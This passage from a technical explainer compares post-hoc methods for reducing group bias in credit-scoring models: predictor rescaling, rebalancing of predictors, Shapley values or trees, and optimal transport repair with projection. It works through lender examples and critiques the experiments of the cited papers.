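The lender now needs values of a for the chosen predictors, and usually wants a frontier of them, found by minimising the penalised objective for each weight ω on bias. When a model is smooth, the standard approach is gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each value of a affects the objective, then adjusts the values slightly to reduce the objective.

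Gradient descent does not work with trees because their output changes only in jumps. For the applicant who works 25 hours, with a reference point of 35, the transformed input is 35 − 10a. If a tree splits at 30 hours, this input exceeds the threshold only when a is below 0.5. As a falls from 1, the tree's output stays constant until a passes 0.5, then jumps. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Adding up thousands of applicants and hundreds of trees produces many small jumps at different values of a, but the derivative between jumps is still zero, even where the objective has an obvious overall slope.

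Bayesian optimisation treats the objective as a black box, so it needs no derivatives. The lender first evaluates the objective at some randomly chosen combinations of settings. A statistical model that is quick to compute then uses these results to predict the objective at untried combinations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The lender next tries a combination where the predicted value is low or the uncertainty is high, updates the statistical model with the result, and repeats. Each trial is more informative than a random guess, at least while there are few settings to tune.

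The M1 experiment in the 2021 paper used 400 random settings, followed by 50 Bayesian steps for each of 21 values of ω. The random trials can be reused for every ω because changing ω only changes how the stored loss and bias are combined.

The search's random settings do not depend on the data, so the error in each estimate of the objective shrinks like 1/√K with K applicants. The Bayesian steps, however, choose later settings using earlier results on the same applicants, so they can favour settings that suit that sample by chance. In the worst case, the bound on the error grows with the square root of the number of trials, a factor of about 21 for 450 trials. The paper suggests using a reusable holdout, which limits how much each query reveals about the data, but does not implement it.

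### Maps for predictors that favour both groups

A single factor a is too coarse when a predictor favours one group at low values and the other at high values, which happens when the groups differ mainly in spread. In the earlier example with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 2, positive and negative bias were each about 0.40. If the score comes from a single predictor with these distributions, symmetric compression with a = 0.5 reduces both to 0.20. A lender that must reduce only positive bias, or wants to keep the negative part to offset other predictors, needs to treat the two halves separately.

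The asymmetric map does this with two factors:

T(t) = t* + a₋(t − t*) when t is below t*,

T(t) = t* + a₊(t − t*) when t is above t*.

Setting a₋ = 0.5 and a₊ = 1 in the example, with t* = 0, halves the positive bias to 0.20 and leaves the negative bias at 0.40. The drawback is a second free parameter per predictor.

The synthetic dataset M2 tests whether the extra parameters of asymmetric maps are worthwhile. Two of its five predictors, X₁ and X₄, have different spreads in the two groups, so each favours one group over part of its range and the other group over another part. The selection rule picked these two and X₃, which gives three parameters with symmetric maps and six with asymmetric ones. The asymmetric maps produced a better frontier.

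The 2021 paper also tries a local map for predictors on which the groups differ only within some range of values:

T(t) = t − (1 − a)(t − t*) exp(−(t − t*)² / 2σ²).

Near t*, this map behaves like the basic one. Several multiples of σ away, the exponential is close to zero, so the value barely changes. If men and women differed only in how many work between 25 and 35 hours, the lender could compress that range without disturbing the difference between 10 and 50 hours. In the experiment on a fourth dataset, M4, t* for the two predictors that differed locally between groups was set at the value where the gap between the groups' cumulative distributions is widest. The local maps gave a better frontier than the global ones.

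### How far the 2021 experiments go

These experiments mainly compare rescaling with hyperparameter search, which looks for a less biased model by varying the settings of the training algorithm. The 2021 paper varied the number of trees (40 to 250), the number of leaves, the depth and the learning rate, retraining the model each time and using the same Bayesian optimiser and bias penalty. It then applied rescaling to the best-performing model from this search, using asymmetric maps whose factors could each range from 0.5 to 2.

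Rescaling did better on M1, M2 and a third dataset, M3. According to the paper, this is because each retraining minimises prediction error without regard to bias, so hyperparameter search can influence bias only indirectly, mostly by making the model cruder. Performance then drops while the bias hardly changes. This seems right for these datasets, since no tree depth setting specifically reduces the model's reliance on X₃.

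M3 is the hardest of the three for rescaling because all five predictors favour group 0, so none can offset the others. In the true model for M3, halving X₁ and X₃, which differ most between groups, and doubling the other three still lowers the KS bias from about 0.15 to 0.08. This increases the relative influence of the predictors on which the groups are nearly equal, but somewhat reduces accuracy. The paper argues that such a dataset is unrealistic because real groups usually have some predictors in their favour.

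All this evidence comes from synthetic data that suit the method. In M1 to M3, the true log-odds is a plain sum of five numerical predictors, so rescaling an input has the same effect as changing its coefficient. In such linear models, rescaling is also equivalent to rebalancing Shapley values. The predictors are independent within each group, and none are categorical. The results are plotted as curves, with few numbers to show the size of the advantage. Rescaling beats hyperparameter search when a few separate numerical predictors carry the bias, but these experiments don't test it on data like a credit file with hundreds of overlapping columns.

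### Many predictors, categories and unfamiliar inputs

The most obvious limit is the number of predictors. Each one adds a dimension to the search, and Bayesian optimisation loses its advantage over guessing as dimensions increase. Franks and colleagues therefore rescaled only selected predictors on their larger datasets, and report that the search performed poorly when they included all of them. However, bias from the unchanged predictors remains unless rescaling the others happens to cancel it.

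Each trial also takes a fair amount of computation, because changing an input means running the whole model again for every applicant instead of reusing stored outputs. With 10,000 applicants, the 1,450 trials in the M1 experiment would need 14.5 million new scores. Existing Shapley algorithms can explain a rescaled model, since it is the base model with different inputs, but the lender has to run them again for each candidate model it wants to explain.

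The map does not work for categorical predictors whose codes are in an arbitrary order. For example, a table might code occupation as 0 for clerical, 1 for sales and 2 for transport. Pulling these codes towards their mean can move a clerical worker across a split, so that the model scores them as a sales worker, without reducing any meaningful difference between the two. Rescaling is safer for ordered codes, such as age bands coded 0, 1 and 2, because a value between two bands makes sense.

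Franks and colleagues apply the linear map to numerical predictors and use a separate weight to adjust categorical ones. A lender could do something similar by mixing an applicant's score with the average score the model gives when other categories replace the applicant's own. The mixing weight plays the role of a, and the model never receives a code between two categories. It is unclear how much this separate treatment contributed to the results on UCI Adult, because in one posted version of the study the main text describes the five rescaled predictors as numerical, but the appendix includes relationship and marital status among them.

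The last weakness, which is harder to detect, is that rescaling can produce rows that hardly ever occurred in training. Suppose the base model uses income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, and the lender compresses only income. An applicant with an income of $20,000 and a debt of $15,000 has a ratio of 0.75. If the map raises the income to $35,000, the ratio should fall to 0.43, but the model still receives 0.75. The model was trained on no real borrowers like this, so its score depends on whichever splits the row happens to fall through. Recalibration can't repair such errors, because it gives the same correction to everyone with the same score.

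Expansion has a related problem. A tree's prediction is constant beyond its outermost splits, so raising an already high income further changes nothing. A neural network may instead extrapolate to an extreme score. The experiments on M1 to M3 could not reveal problems with inconsistent rows, because their predictors were drawn independently and could occur in any combination. Before using a rescaled model, a lender should check how many transformed rows lie far from every training row, and how well the model performs on those applicants.

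## What is rebalanced: predictors, Shapley values or trees

Rebalancing leaves each applicant's data as it is and corrects the score instead, so the base model never has to score the inconsistent rows that predictor rescaling can create. Franks and colleagues write the adjusted raw score as

f(x) − θ₀ − θ₁w₁(x) − … − θᵣwᵣ(x),

where each w is a fixed function of the applicant's predictors and each θ is a free parameter. The lender computes f and every w once per applicant and stores the results. A tree's output may jump as income changes, but the adjusted score is a straight-line function of each θ, so the lender can search by gradient descent even when the base model consists of trees.

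The lender still has to choose the functions w. Franks and colleagues offer three choices: functions of single predictors, the base model's Shapley values, and its trees. To compare them, it helps to write the score in the lender's table as a sum,

f = [full time] + [no missed payment] + [full time and no missed payment],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. This gives the same scores as before: 3, 1, 1 and 0. The last term is the interaction between the two predictors.

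### Additive correction

Additive correction subtracts a separate function of each predictor:

adjusted score = f(x) − θ₀ − θ₁w₁(x₁) − … − θₙwₙ(xₙ).

The simplest version sets each w equal to the predictor, so there is one free parameter per predictor plus the constant. It needs only the base score and the columns of the table, so it works with any model that returns a score. A categorical predictor such as occupation needs a yes-or-no column for each of its values, because subtracting a multiple of an arbitrary code would be meaningless, and each column adds a free parameter.

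Suppose the lender subtracts 1.8 points from everyone who works full time. This lowers the men's average by 1.44 and the women's by 0.72, which closes the 0.72 gap between the averages. The four scores become 1.2, −0.8, 1 and 0. The Wasserstein bias falls from 0.72 to 0.13, half of it positive and half negative. Some bias remains because working full time had added two points for applicants with a clean record but only one for those with a missed payment, so subtracting 1.8 from both is too little for the first group and too much for the second. A full-time worker with a missed payment now scores 0.8 below a part-time worker with the same record.

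No function of hours alone can fix both errors. The lender could add functions of pairs of predictors, which Franks and colleagues note are often still easy to explain, but a table with 20 predictors has 190 pairs.

Additive correction can also bring in a predictor that the base model ignores. Suppose the table records which of two magazines carried the advertisement an applicant answered, and that one magazine has more male readers but the choice of magazine is unrelated to repayment. The correction could lower the scores of that magazine's readers, which would narrow the gap only by using the magazine as a stand-in for sex. A lender can prevent this by restricting the correction to predictors that the base model already uses.

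### Shapley rebalancing

Shapley rebalancing multiplies each predictor's contribution to the score by its own factor. If φᵢ(x) is the Shapley value of predictor i for an applicant, then

adjusted score = (average base score − θ₀) + (1 − θ₁)φ₁(x) + … + (1 − θₙ)φₙ(x).

When every θ is zero, this is the base score, because the Shapley values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. The method's input is a table of Shapley values with one row per applicant and one column per predictor. The method has as many free parameters as linear additive correction.

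In the lender's table, the average score is 1.88, and changing the factor on hours has these effects:

| Applicant | Base score | Hours | Payments | Hours halved | Hours removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time, no missed payment | 3 | +0.76 | +0.36 | 2.62 | 2.24 |
| Full time, missed payment | 1 | +0.56 | −1.44 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Part time, no missed payment | 1 | −1.14 | +0.26 | 1.57 | 2.14 |
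| Part time, missed payment | 0 | −0.84 | −1.04 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

Halving the contribution of hours halves the Wasserstein bias, from 0.72 to 0.36. The part-time worker with a clean record, who used to score the same as the full-time worker with a missed payment, now scores 0.85 higher. For any threshold between those two scores, the lender approves all applicants with a clean record and no others. They make up 80% of each sex, so the gap in approval rates between the sexes is zero. Above that range the gap is still 32 points, so the KS bias is unchanged.

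Removing the contribution of hours leaves a Wasserstein bias of 0.064, the bias explanation of missed payments from the previous section. This bias remains because multiplying the contribution of hours by zero removes only the share of the interaction credited to hours.

Shapley values are in units of score, so this method handles categorical predictors more naturally than predictor rescaling does. If being a sales worker contributes −0.2, halving the contribution gives −0.1, with no need to define a midpoint between sales and transport. But a single factor shrinks favourable and unfavourable contributions alike, which is the same problem that led to asymmetric maps in predictor rescaling.

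### Tree rebalancing

Tree rebalancing gives new weights to the trees of a boosted model. If the base score is the sum of trees T₁ to Tₘ, the basic version is

adjusted score = −θ₀ + (1 − θ₁)T₁(x) + … + (1 − θₘ)Tₘ(x),

with some of the θ possibly fixed at zero so that those trees keep their full weight. The method takes as input the output of every tree for every applicant.

Suppose the three terms of the lender's score are three trees. Setting the weights of the two that involve hours to zero leaves only the tree for missed payments. The scores become 1, 0, 1 and 0, the two sexes have identical score distributions, and the model still separates good payment records from bad ones. Additive correction and Shapley rebalancing cannot produce this model, because they cannot remove the interaction without removing everything else.

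The result of tree rebalancing depends on how the base model is built. The same four scores could come from a single tree with two tests, as in the first version of the example. Tree rebalancing would then have only one weight to change, so it could only scale all four scores together. It also requires a model that is a sum of trees, so a lender who uses a tabular foundation model cannot use it, but can still apply additive correction or Shapley rebalancing.

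Real boosted models instead have too many trees. A thousand separate weights can easily fit chance patterns, and it is hard to know which few trees to adjust. Franks and colleagues therefore adjust combinations of trees, which they find with principal component analysis. The outputs of the m trees for one applicant form a row of m numbers. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most across applicants, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

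For the three trees in the example, the first component is approximately

0.65 [full time] + 0.24 [no missed payment] + 0.72 [full time and no missed payment].

This component accounts for 70% of the total variance. The two trees that involve hours have the largest weights in it because their outputs tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting the component once (θ₁ = 1) leaves the trees with weights of 0.35, 0.76 and 0.28, so the tree for missed payments keeps about three quarters of its weight. Adjusting this one free parameter reduces the difference between men's and women's average scores by about two thirds, from 0.72 to 0.23.

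In general, if component k gives tree j the weight αₖⱼ, the final weight of tree j is

1 − θ₁α₁ⱼ − … − θᵣαᵣⱼ.

Every tree can still change, but r numbers determine all the changes. Franks and colleagues used the first 40 components in their experiments on models with up to 1,000 trees. The analysis ranks components by variance, without using the group or outcome labels. A combination of trees that varies little overall but differs between the groups can therefore fall outside the first 40, in which case the search cannot adjust it directly.

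The tree outputs can also take up a lot of memory. A million applicants and a thousand trees give a billion numbers, or about 8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Franks and colleagues suggest processing the applicants in batches, which reduces parallel computation, or using a sparse form of the analysis in which each component uses only a few trees. Once the lender has computed the 40 components, it needs to keep only 40 numbers per applicant for the search.

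### When three of the methods are the same

For a linear score, Shapley rebalancing, linear additive correction and predictor rescaling can all produce the same models. The example with two normal predictors shows why. The base score is x₁ + x₂, and the predictors' averages over both groups are 0.5 and 0. The Shapley values are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ because the score is linear, so each predictor contributes its difference from its average, whichever predictor is revealed first.

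Additive correction gives

−θ₀ + (1 − θ₁)x₁ + (1 − θ₂)x₂.

Shapley rebalancing gives

(0.5 − θ₀) + (1 − θ₁)(x₁ − 0.5) + (1 − θ₂)x₂.

Predictor rescaling, with factors a₁ and a₂ and the averages as reference points, gives

0.5 + a₁(x₁ − 0.5) + a₂x₂.

If we set a₁ = 1 − θ₁ and a₂ = 1 − θ₂, all three have the same coefficients on x₁ and x₂. They differ only in the constant, which θ₀ can set to any value in the first two and the recalibration step can shift in the third. All three methods can therefore produce any model of the form c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, as long as the lender allows the same range of factors in each. For instance, halving the weight of x₁ reduces bias by the same amount in all three.

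The same argument works for any number of predictors, as long as each has a non-zero coefficient in the base model. If a coefficient is zero, as with the two magazines, rescaling the predictor changes nothing and its Shapley value is zero for everyone, but additive correction can still give it a weight.

The equivalence breaks down once the predictors interact. Suppose the base score is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with the same predictors and groups as before. The average score is now 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1. Revealing the predictors in both orders and averaging gives the Shapley values

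φ₁ = (x₁ − 0.5)(1 + x₂/2) and φ₂ = x₂(1.25 + x₁/2).

Each predictor gets half of the interaction. If the lender now uses each method to take out x₁, leaving the setting for x₂ alone, the results differ:

| Method | Adjusted score | Wasserstein bias |
|---|---|---|
| Additive correction, θ₁ = 1 | x₂ + x₁x₂ | 0.68 |
| Shapley rebalancing, θ₁ = 1 | 0.5 + 1.25x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂ | 0.40 |
| Predictor rescaling, a₁ = 0 | 0.5 + 1.5x₂ | 0 |

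All three methods equalise the groups' average scores, but additive correction leaves the whole interaction between x₁ and x₂ in place, and Shapley rebalancing leaves half of it. Since x₁ is usually larger in group 0, the interaction spreads that group's scores more widely, which favours group 0 at high thresholds and group 1 at low ones. Predictor rescaling replaces x₁ with its average before the model multiplies it by x₂, so the score no longer depends on x₁.

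No other settings would let additive correction or Shapley rebalancing produce 0.5 + 1.5x₂. Additive correction always leaves a coefficient of 1 on x₁x₂. Shapley rebalancing with factors b₁ and b₂ leaves coefficients of b₁ on x₁ and (b₁ + b₂)/2 on x₁x₂. These are both zero only when b₁ and b₂ are zero, which makes the score a constant.

Predictor rescaling does better in this example, but not necessarily in general. It removes x₁ from the interaction even when the interaction helps predict repayment, and it can't weaken the interaction and the effect of x₁ alone separately. Tree rebalancing can, if the two are in different trees.

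### Explaining the adjusted score

Rebalanced models are easy to explain because of the linearity of Shapley values. Write E(f) for the list of Shapley values that an applicant gets under model f. Constants have no effect on it, so

E(adjusted model) = E(f) − θ₁E(w₁) − … − θᵣE(wᵣ).

The lender computes E(f) and each E(w) once and reuses them for every model on the frontier.

The part-time applicant with no missed payment has Shapley values of −1.14 for hours and +0.26 for payments. If the lender uses additive correction to subtract one point from full-time workers, then w = [full time]. Since 60% of applicants work full time, w averages 0.6. It is 0 for this applicant, so its Shapley values are −0.6 for hours and 0 for payments. Subtracting these from the original values gives −1.14 + 0.6 = −0.54 for hours and leaves payments at +0.26. The new values sum to −0.28, which matches the difference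 between the applicant's adjusted score of 1 and the new average of 1.88 − 0.6 = 1.28.

The time the first computation takes depends on the base model. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees. It names Linear TreeShap as the most efficient algorithm so far, with a running time proportional to the number of leaves times the depth of the tree. These algorithms process the model one tree at a time, so they also produce the explanations that tree rebalancing needs.

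The choice of algorithm matters in a large portfolio. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in hidden predictors from a background sample of applicants, and the computation per explanation grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the sample size. With 1,000 trees of 64 leaves and a sample of 1,000 people, that is 64 million operations, up to a constant factor. Franks and colleagues cite a faster algorithm for oblivious trees, which apply the same test at every branch of the same depth, as in CatBoost. Its computation grows with the number of trees times the logarithm of the number of leaves, or about 6,000 operations in the same case.

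A common shortcut, path-dependent TreeSHAP, handles hidden predictors by weighting each branch by the number of training rows that went down it. Two models with identical scores but different trees can get different explanations, so the method is not linear in the model's scores. It still suits tree rebalancing, because it computes an explanation for each tree separately and adds them up.

Shapley rebalancing is harder to explain exactly because its correction functions are themselves Shapley values, so the rule above requires Shapley values of Shapley values. The contribution of missed payments, for example, also depends on hours, so an exact explanation has to divide it between the two predictors again. Franks and colleagues say exact explanation is feasible for oblivious trees, whose Shapley values are constant within regions that match the leaves. For other models, they allow a heuristic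 that explains predictor i by its original Shapley value times its new factor, (1 − θᵢ)φᵢ.

The heuristic explanations add up correctly, but they can attribute the score to the wrong predictor. Suppose the lender removes the contribution of hours, and a full-time worker with a missed payment asks why the score is 1.44 below average. The heuristic attributes all of it to the missed payment. The exact Shapley values are −1.36 for the missed payment and −0.08 for hours, because this applicant would have scored higher as a part-time worker. The error is small in this example but grows with the strength of the interaction. Franks and colleagues prefer additive correction to the heuristic unless interactions are crucial to a good frontier.

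### Do the reasons change?

Even an exact explanation of the adjusted model will differ from the original explanation, and sometimes it should. In the lender's base model, the average size of a Shapley value is 0.86 for hours and 0.51 for missed payments, so hours is the more important predictor. If the lender halves the contribution of hours, its heuristic figure drops to 0.43 and missed payments becomes the most important predictor. The new ranking reflects the lender's aim of relying less on hours.

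In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) measured how much such rankings change under one mitigation method, exponentiated gradient reduction, which imposes a fairness constraint during training. Their constraint was equality of odds between Black and non-Black people, not statistical parity, and they did not test rebalancing or any other post-hoc method.

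They trained four types of model on three datasets: urinary tract infections in young children (7 predictors), reoffending in COMPAS (9 predictors) and major bleeding in heart patients on blood thinners (210 predictors). For each model, they ranked the predictors by average absolute Shapley value before and after mitigation, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

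Across all patients or defendants, the correlation was 0.95 or 0.96 for logistic regression on every dataset. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, it was 0.82 on the infection data, 0.88 on COMPAS and 0.95 on the bleeding data. Neural networks changed most, with correlations of 0.61, 0.67 and 0.91. The changes sometimes differed across groups. For a random forest on COMPAS, the correlation was 0.72 among Black defendants and 0.87 among other defendants.

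These correlations are more informative than the significance tests reported with them. Anderson and Visweswaran tested whether each correlation differed from zero, and when a test was not significant, they described the rankings as significantly different. The result depends heavily on the number of predictors. A correlation of 0.89 counted as a changed ranking on the infection data, which has 7 predictors, at the stricter of their two significance levels, while 0.76 counted as stable on the bleeding data, which has 210.

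The explanations may also have been stable on the bleeding data because those models started with a gap in error rates of at most 0.077, so the constraint had little to correct. The gaps on COMPAS started above 0.30. The lowest overall correlation, 0.61, belongs to a neural network that mitigation had made almost useless, since the share of children with infections that it detected fell from 53% to about 1%.

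## Optimal transport projection: repairing scores by group, then removing the group label

Rescaling and rebalancing search for an adjustment to the base model that narrows the gap between groups, while optimal transport projection first constructs scores with no gap. The lender uses the group label to repair everyone's score until both groups have the same score distribution. Because the law limits the use of that label in decisions, the lender then trains a new model to predict the repaired scores from the predictors alone. The repair is optimal in a precise sense, but this second step, the projection, loses that optimality and usually brings back part of the gap.

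### Repair by rank

Suppose the lender has scored five men and five women. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest, then replaces each score with the average of the two scores at the same position.

| Position in own group | Man's score | Woman's score | Repaired score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
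| Fourth | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The repair reduces the Wasserstein bias from 0.18 to zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender now approves two men and two women instead of three men and one woman. The repair uses the group label directly, so a man who had a score of 0.85 now has 0.75, while a woman who had the same score now has 0.90.

For a whole population, let pₖ be group k's share of all applicants. As before, Fₖ turns a score into a rank within group k, and Qₖ turns a rank back into a score. The repaired score of a person in group k with predictors x is

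f̄(x, k) = p₀Q₀(u) + p₁Q₁(u), where u = Fₖ(f(x)).

With more than two groups, the sum has more terms. Every group's scores end up with the same distribution, called the Wasserstein barycentre of the group distributions, which has the smallest average squared transport distance to them.

The weights pₖ determine how far each group's scores move. If 80% of the applicants were men, the repaired score in the middle row would be 0.71, so the man would lose 0.04 and the woman would gain 0.16. *Fairness Explainability using Optimal Transport with Applications in Image Classification* (2023) states that, for two groups, a person's shift is the distance to the equally ranked score in the other group, multiplied by the other group's share of the population. It also divides that distance into an explicit part, which is how much the model's output would change if only the group label were flipped, and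 an implicit part, which is the remainder. The lender's base model has no group column, so its explicit part is zero and the repair corrects only implicit bias.

The formula assumes that no two people in a group have the same score. Boosted trees produce tied scores, which can affect the result substantially. In the lender's four-row table, 64% of men share the top raw score of 3, and the formula gives them all the highest rank in the tie. Applied literally, it leaves every man's score unchanged, changes the women's scores from 3, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 0.5, and reduces the Wasserstein bias only from 0.72 to 0.62. The usual remedy is to break ties at random, for instance by adding a little noise to the scores before ranking them. The noise affects only the new model's training targets, so applicants with identical data still get identical scores.

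### Why the average of the ranks is optimal

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen et al., 2020) and separate work by Le Gouic et al. (2020) proved that this repair is the most accurate way to reach exact parity when the model can use the group label. Among all scores with the same distribution in every group, the repaired score has the smallest expected squared error, provided that the original score is the true expected outcome given the predictors and the group.

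The argument takes two steps. Suppose that both groups must end up with some common distribution, whose score at rank u is R(u). The cheapest way to move a group there, in squared distance, is to keep its members in order, for the same reason that pairing by rank minimised the average move earlier. The total cost is then

p₀ ∫ (Q₀(u) − R(u))² du + p₁ ∫ (Q₁(u) − R(u))² du.

The lender can choose R(u) separately at every rank, and the weighted average of Q₀(u) and Q₁(u) minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to them. This gives the formula above, with a minimum cost of p₀p₁ ∫ (Q₀(u) − Q₁(u))² du. In the two-predictor example, where f(x) = x₁ + x₂ and the groups' scores are 1 apart at every rank, the repair subtracts 0.5 from everyone in group 0 and adds 0.5 to everyone in group 1, so the cost is 0.25.

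This result depends on using squared distance. If the lender minimised the average absolute change in score instead, the best target at each rank would be a weighted median. The larger group would keep its scores, and only the smaller group's scores would change. If the groups were the same size, any value between the two scores would be equally good. The result also has no direct implications for cross-entropy or AUC.

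*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* can guarantee parity for any data distribution, even with a poor base model, because parity needs only good estimates of ranks within each group. The theorem's accuracy guarantee does depend on the base model, since repairing a bad forecast makes it fair but not accurate. In the experiments, error rose by a smaller proportion than unfairness fell, but the predictor still had the group label when it scored people.

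The repair preserves the order of people within each group, so a woman who ranked above another woman before the repair still does afterwards.

### Stopping part of the way

A lender who does not want to pay for full parity can mix the two scores:

partially repaired score = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̄(x, k).

This is the base score at α = 0 and the fully repaired score at α = 1. The distance between the groups at every rank is multiplied by 1 − α, and so is the Wasserstein bias. Each person's score moves a fraction α of the full distance, so the squared error added by the repair grows with α².

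| Share of the repair, α | Wasserstein bias left | Added squared error, as a share of full repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 64% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The first reductions in unfairness therefore lower accuracy only slightly. Chzhen and Schreuder (2022) proved that no other score does better at any point along this path. They measure unfairness by the average squared transport distance from each group's distribution to the barycentre, and look for the most accurate score that keeps at most a fraction α of the original unfairness. Their use of α can confuse readers who move between papers. The best score is a mixture with weight √α on the base score and 1 − √α on the repaired one. For example, keeping a quarter of the unfairness means mixing the two scores equally, and loses a quarter as much accuracy as full repair.

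When the group label is available, a single formula with one adjustable parameter gives the whole frontier between squared error and this measure of unfairness, so no search is needed. This makes the repair an attractive target for a model that has to work without the label.

### Averaging out the label

The new model has to give one score to everyone with predictors x, whatever their group. The obvious choice is the average repaired score of such people,

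f̃(x) = f̄(x, 0) · P(G = 0 | x) + f̄(x, 1) · P(G = 1 | x),

where P(G = k | x) is the probability that someone with these predictors belongs to group k. Mathematically this is a projection: of all functions of x alone, f̃ is the closest to the repaired score in expected squared distance. Franks and colleagues take the idea from an earlier patent publication by the Discover group.

A lender could compute f̃ from this formula by training a second model to predict the group from the predictors. The result would be awkward to explain. Each repaired score comes from applying a rank function and then an average of quantile functions to the base score, and the formula multiplies the repaired scores by the second model's output. The lender would also have to keep a model that guesses applicants' sex from their credit files.

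Franks and colleagues instead train one ordinary classifier to output f̃(x) directly. The classifier takes only labels of 0 or 1, but the repaired scores are fractions, so each row appears twice in the training data. One copy has label 1 and is weighted by the repaired score, and the other has label 0 and is weighted by one minus that score.

Take the man and the woman who both had a base score of 0.85, and suppose that their predictors are identical. The training table then contains these four rows:

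| Person | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 0.75 |
| Man | 0 | 0.25 |
| Woman | 1 | 0.90 |
| Woman | 0 | 0.10 |

All four rows have the same predictors, so the classifier must give them one probability q. Its weighted cross-entropy is −1.65 ln q − 0.35 ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q is the share of the weight on label 1. That share is 1.65/2 = 0.825, the average of 0.75 and 0.90. If three women had these predictors for every man, the average would be (0.75 + 3 × 0.90)/4 ≈ 0.86, so the score would rise slightly above the original 0.85 instead of falling.

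The weights must lie between 0 and 1, so the lender repairs probabilities here rather than log-odds. This changes the targets slightly. For example, averaging log-odds in the bottom row of the first table would give 0.91 instead of 0.90.

The group label enters only through the weights, and the classifier never predicts it explicitly. Few people in real tables have identical rows, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones. In their experiments, Franks and colleagues used a CatBoost model, which can grow many more trees than the other methods have parameters.

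One new model is enough for every degree of repair. The average of a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so projecting the partially repaired score gives

(1 − α) f(x) + α f̃(x).

The lender trains f̃ once and then varies α. The adjusted score is a weighted sum of the two models' outputs, so its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of the two models' Shapley values. Mixing log-odds gives a valid score for any α, but mixing probabilities guarantees one only when α is between 0 and 1.

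### How much of the gap survives

The best imitation of a fair score need not be fair. In the two-predictor example, the groups are equal in size and differ only in the mean of X₁, so the probability that someone belongs to group 0 is σ(x₁ − 0.5), where σ is the logistic function. The repair subtracts 0.5 from group 0 and adds 0.5 to group 1. Averaging these two corrections gives the projected score

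f̃(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 − σ(x₁ − 0.5).

An applicant with x₁ = 1 has a 62% chance of belonging to group 0. The full repair, which uses the group label, would lower this person's score by 0.5 if they were in group 0 and raise it by 0.5 if they were in group 1. The projection lowers it by only 0.12. The average correction is −0.10 in group 0 and +0.10 in group 1, so the projection reduces the gap between the groups' average scores from 1 to about 0.80, while the full repair reduces it to zero.

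The fraction closed, about 20%, has a general interpretation. Whenever the repair moves each group by a constant, the projection closes a fraction of the average gap equal to

Var(P(G = 0 | X)) / Var(G),

which is the share of the variation in the group label that the predictors can explain. If the means of X₁ were 3 apart instead of 1, the predictors would identify the group far more reliably, and the projection would close about 80% of the gap. Predictors that reveal nothing about the group would close none of it, but then the scores would not differ between the groups in the first place. The trouble lies in between, where the predictors carry enough information about the group to produce a gap and too little to undo it person by person.

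In this example, the projection mostly flattens the effect of X₁, because the logistic curve subtracted from x₁ is almost a straight line near its centre. The projected score has a Wasserstein bias of 0.80 and a KS bias of about 0.24. Compressing X₁ with a factor of a = 0.8, as in predictor rescaling, gives almost exactly the same figures. For a linear score with a simple shift between groups, repair and projection therefore do roughly what a single rescaling parameter could do. The advantage of projection has to come from models in which the gap varies along the scale, or in which several predictors jointly indicate the group, because it finds such patterns without anyone having to specify them.

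After projection, scores within a group are also no longer guaranteed to keep their order. For example, suppose one woman has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, and another has x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1.9. Their base scores are 1.0 and 0.9, and the repair with labels keeps the first woman ahead. After projection, their scores are 0.68 and 1.22. The first woman's high x₁ makes her look like a member of group 0, so the projected model adjusts her score in the wrong direction.

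### Past full repair

If the projected correction closes only a fifth of the gap, the lender might scale it up by a factor of five. The mixture (1 − α) f(x) + α f̃(x) is still a well-defined score when α exceeds 1. In the two-predictor example, the average gap is 1 − 0.204α, which reaches zero at α ≈ 4.9.

The score at that point is

x₁ + x₂ + 4.9 × (0.5 − σ(x₁ − 0.5)).

For x₁ between −1.5 and 2.5, a range that covers 93% of applicants, this differs from 0.5 + x₂ by at most about 0.13. The correction has almost erased X₁, so cross-entropy is close to the 0.616 obtained earlier by fixing X₁ at its mean. The remaining effect of X₁ is partly reversed, because the score falls as x₁ rises between about −0.4 and 1.4, where 58% of applicants lie. With x₂ = 0, an applicant with x₁ = 1 gets 0.40 and one with x₁ = 0 gets 0.60, although the first is more likely to repay. In this example the reversal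 first appears when α exceeds 4.

This matters for the experiments of Franks and colleagues, because they describe their procedure in two ways that do not agree. In one description, they generated fifteen models by linear interpolation between the base model and the new CatBoost model, which would mean α between 0 and 1. In the other, they used fifteen evenly spaced values of √α from 0 to 5. Only three of these values, 0, 0.36 and 0.71, are below full repair, and the other twelve overshoot it. The range is also ambiguous. If the weight on the new model is √α, in the spirit of Chzhen and Schreuder's notation, the largest weight is 5. If the weight is α, as in the formula for partial repair, the largest is 25, and in the two-predictor example that would turn a gap of 1 in favour of group 0 into one of about 4 in favour of group 1.

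We think they probably extrapolated, since a projection that stopped at α = 1 could leave most of the bias and would produce a short frontier. Extrapolating does not invalidate the results, because the convex envelope excludes any model that another outperforms. But a lender that copies the method should know which part of its frontier comes from extrapolation and check those models for predictors whose effect has changed direction.

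### The best score without the label

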